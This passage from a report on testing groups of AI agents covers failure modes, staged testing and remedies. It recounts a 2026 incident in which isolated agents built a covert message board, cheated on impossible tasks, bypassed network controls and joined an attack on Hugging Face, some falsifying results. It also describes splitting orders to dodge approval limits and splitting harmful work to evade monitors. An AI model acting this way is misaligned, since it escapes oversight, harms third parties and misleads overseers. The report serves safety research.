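### Six failure modes and a staged approach

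Reid and colleagues describe six ways a group can fail even when one organisation controls all its agents. The last column of the table gives a likely reason a test of one agent would miss each failure.

| Failure mode | What happens in the group | What a test of one agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's mistake becomes the others' input | The others work well on correct input |
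| Communication failures | Two agents understand a word differently | Each uses the word correctly in its own field |
| Monoculture collapse | Copies of one model share a blind spot | An error that looks isolated |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | No majority to follow |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | Nobody to misjudge |
| Mixed motives | Agents with different targets obstruct one another | The agent meets its own target |

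Individual tests measure how often each agent fails, but not how often agents fail together. This gap is clearest in a monoculture. Suppose five agents check each payment for fraud, and each misses 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, all five miss only one fraud in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, all five can miss the same 10%. Individual tests find a 10% miss rate in both cases.

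Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages:

1. Simulations of simplified problems, in which the real agents interact.
2. Tests under realistic conditions but in full isolation.
3. A small pilot in the real world, with extra safety controls and human supervision.
4. Full deployment, with monitoring for both known and unknown problems.

If the results of one stage don't match those of the stage before, the report advises testers to find out why before they continue. This is sensible, but the report is a guide for practitioners and doesn't compare the staged approach with any other. It also warns that close human supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

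To allow for differences between simulation and the real world, the report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. But if the testers saw no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. They could instead multiply the highest failure rate consistent with that result. After 100 runs without a failure, that rate is about 3%, so a safety factor of 5 would give 15%. The choice of factor is still a matter of judgement.

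*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues, also covers agents that belong to different owners. It distinguishes between agents that fail to coordinate, agents that fight and agents that collude when they shouldn't. Hammond and colleagues warned that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

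Writing for the same foundation, Anderson (2026) says in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety of individual agents often fails to carry over to groups. He found almost no tests of groups in the system cards that companies publish with new models. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. The Gradient Institute has since extended its work beyond a single organisation. Its new study, described in GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, distinguishes between agents under one organisation, agents under cooperating organisations, and agents that meet on the open internet.

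### About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber security test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As part of the investigation, METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days.

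The test assumed that the agents were isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, every run had its own container, a closed-off computing environment. But the containers were connected, though only through a shared internal service for installing software, where agents could leave traces that other agents could read.

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the message board, and over the following days agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, assigned tasks and developed rules for avoiding conflicts. At times, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board. Over 90% of them joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

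Much of the pressure to cheat came from impossible tasks. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way, which led many agents to look for a way to cheat. METR reports that the group reached milestones that similar agents probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Testing an agent alone can't reveal this willingness to help, because it has no other agents to help.

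A single-agent test could still have revealed the first step, because in May an agent with an impossible task had already tried on its own to get around its restrictions. Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been easier to influence than the rest. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how an average agent would respond to such a board. Researchers could measure that by giving agents the same tasks in a sealed environment, showing the recorded messages to only half of the agents, and comparing the two halves.

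Training may also have contributed. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Accepting an assignment from another agent would look like good teamwork in most tests. METR did not investigate whether this training caused the behaviour.

OpenAI hadn't designed these agents to work as a group, so neither the Gradient Institute's list nor the count of 1,024 line-ups would have prompted anyone to test them together. Testers therefore need to look for every place where separate agents can read what others have written, such as shared files, caches and accounts, and treat all the agents with access as one possible group.

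### What each remedy can and can't do

No experiment has compared the main remedies with one another, so the table lists the purpose of each and the resources it requires. Designers can also shorten the agents' memory, which seemed to make committees steadier, but this changes the system rather than checking it.

| Remedy | Use | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and rerunning | Estimates how often the result changes | Many full runs | Rare failures and untried wordings |
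| Varying size and members | Finds thresholds and bad combinations | Larger and more varied test groups | Most combinations remain untested |
| Deterministic replay | Finds what caused one result | Slower servers and complete records | How often the result occurs |
| Logging | Makes group patterns visible | Storage and analysis | Does not stop anything by itself |
| Gradual deployment with limits | Keeps early failures small | Delay and human supervision | Problems that only a larger group has |
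| Checks outside the models | Blocks specified actions | Less useful agents | Harm done through permitted actions |

### Rewording the task and planting a bad message

Rewording has the best experimental support as a way to find fragile decisions, since harmless changes in wording reversed the decisions of the small-model committees. But testing 20 wordings 20 times each takes 400 runs, and a stable result applies only to similar wordings.

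To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend interfering with the simulation rather than repeating it under normal conditions. Suppose one agent starts to misbehave in 0.1% of runs, and the others follow it half the time. The group then fails in 0.05% of runs, and a tester would need about 6,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once. If the tester scripts one agent to misbehave from the start, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing the others follow at least once.

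The scripted test shows that the group is vulnerable, but not how often the failure will happen in use. To predict that, the tester also needs to know how often an agent starts to misbehave, which tests of single agents can help to estimate.

### Changing the size and the members

Anthropic's game-building teams are good evidence for testing at full size, because a trial with ten agents would not have shown the much worse results at 80. An 80-agent test costs at least eight times as much as a ten-agent test if each agent does the same amount of work, and more if every agent reads every message.

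It is less clear which other features are worth varying. Shen and colleagues compared flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke and random structures, and found that structure mattered little, except for the share of agents with deliberately bad instructions. The choice of model mattered much more. In *Physics of Agents*, however, the network alone occasionally determined the outcome. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to vary the models and group size first, then the network.

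### Replay finds a cause but does not show robustness

A deterministic replay reruns a system so that every message comes out the same. It holds the initial conditions $x_0$, the random draws $r_t$ and the numerical errors $e_t$ fixed, so the history $h_t$ must repeat. This requires the same model version, seeds and speaking order, a deterministic server, and a stored copy of every tool's result.

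Once the replay works, an investigator can change one message, let the agents continue from there and see whether the failure still happens. If it disappears, the message made a difference in that run. Ordinary reruns can't show this, because the failure might have disappeared by chance.

A replay in which changing a suspect message removes the failure still needs a control. When many of the agents' choices are near ties, almost any edit can change the later text, so changing a harmless greeting might also remove the failure. Investigators can check this by making several neutral edits at the same point. If the failure still occurs after most of these edits but disappears when the suspect message changes, that is much better evidence that the message's content mattered.

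Exact replays of a run don't measure robustness because they all repeat the same trajectory, so 100 replays count as only one observation of the system. If the original run failed, every replay fails, whether the system normally fails in 1% of runs or 90%. Replaying a successful run also can't show whether changing one word would have made it fail.

The main drawbacks of exact replay are the records it requires and the slower server. It is impossible with many commercial models. METR's investigators couldn't use it either, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, even for its own researchers.

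### Logs that someone has to read

METR could reconstruct the incident only because the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents had survived. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, and the researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR says these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that it can't rule out deliberate deception.

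The logs also covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, had no times for individual actions, and in about 7% of cases included results that agents had falsified. Designers could avoid some of these problems by recording the time of every action and storing the log where agents can't change it.

A monitor that reads each agent's log separately can miss harmful work that is split among several agents. Anderson describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers divided such work into innocent-looking pieces for different Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the overall task. Logs need to record which agents wrote and read each message, so that a monitor can follow an idea through the group.

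Somebody also has to act on what the log contains. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed its cyber tests two days later. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Better records would not have helped much here, because the company already had evidence of the pattern and its senior responders didn't recognise what it meant.

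### Small deployments and limits on actions

Official guidance in 2026 favours gradual deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with other governments' cyber agencies, treats structural risks separately from agents' behaviour. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies recommend isolation, continuous monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions, and call for more evaluations designed for agents. In July, the Directorate also advised organisations to give agents more autonomy only as their own confidence and safeguards improve. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to evaluate how agents interact.

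The argument for starting small comes more from common sense than from experiments. If a purchasing agent can spend only $10,000, it can lose at most that much by misreading a chart. But a small deployment can stay below a threshold that a larger one crosses, as in the groups of 11 and 41. A good record with ten agents is therefore weak evidence about 100, and each increase in size needs a new period of close observation.

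Limits also have to apply to the group's total. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a company requires approval for orders above $10,000, and an agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A daily spending cap across all the agents would prevent this. Human approval takes staff time, and people who review hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them carefully.

### Checks outside the models

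Ordinary software depends less than any other remedy on predicting what a group will do, because it can block an action no matter what the agents have written to one another. For example, limiting each program in Anthropic's job queue to one request a second would have cut the traffic from the busiest programs by a factor of 30, regardless of the model, the wording or the temperature.

The OpenAI incident shows how such checks can fail. OpenAI's network controls relied on the shared service, and agents bypassed the controls after compromising that service. In its report, OpenAI concludes that security controls must be independent of one another, so that a single weakness doesn't defeat them all. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. METR thinks these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents'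 actions, but did not test this.

Stricter isolation can also contribute to agents trying to get around their restrictions. The agent that did so in May needed files from the internet that it couldn't reach. OpenAI had accidentally made its task impossible. Before blocking a tool, testers should check that agents can complete their work without it, and give them an acceptable way to report when they can't.

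Some harm involves no forbidden action. A program can block a payment or a connection to an outside server, but the consultancy team that planned the predatory loans only had to write a business proposal. To catch this kind of harm, someone has to read and judge the proposal before the bank acts on it.
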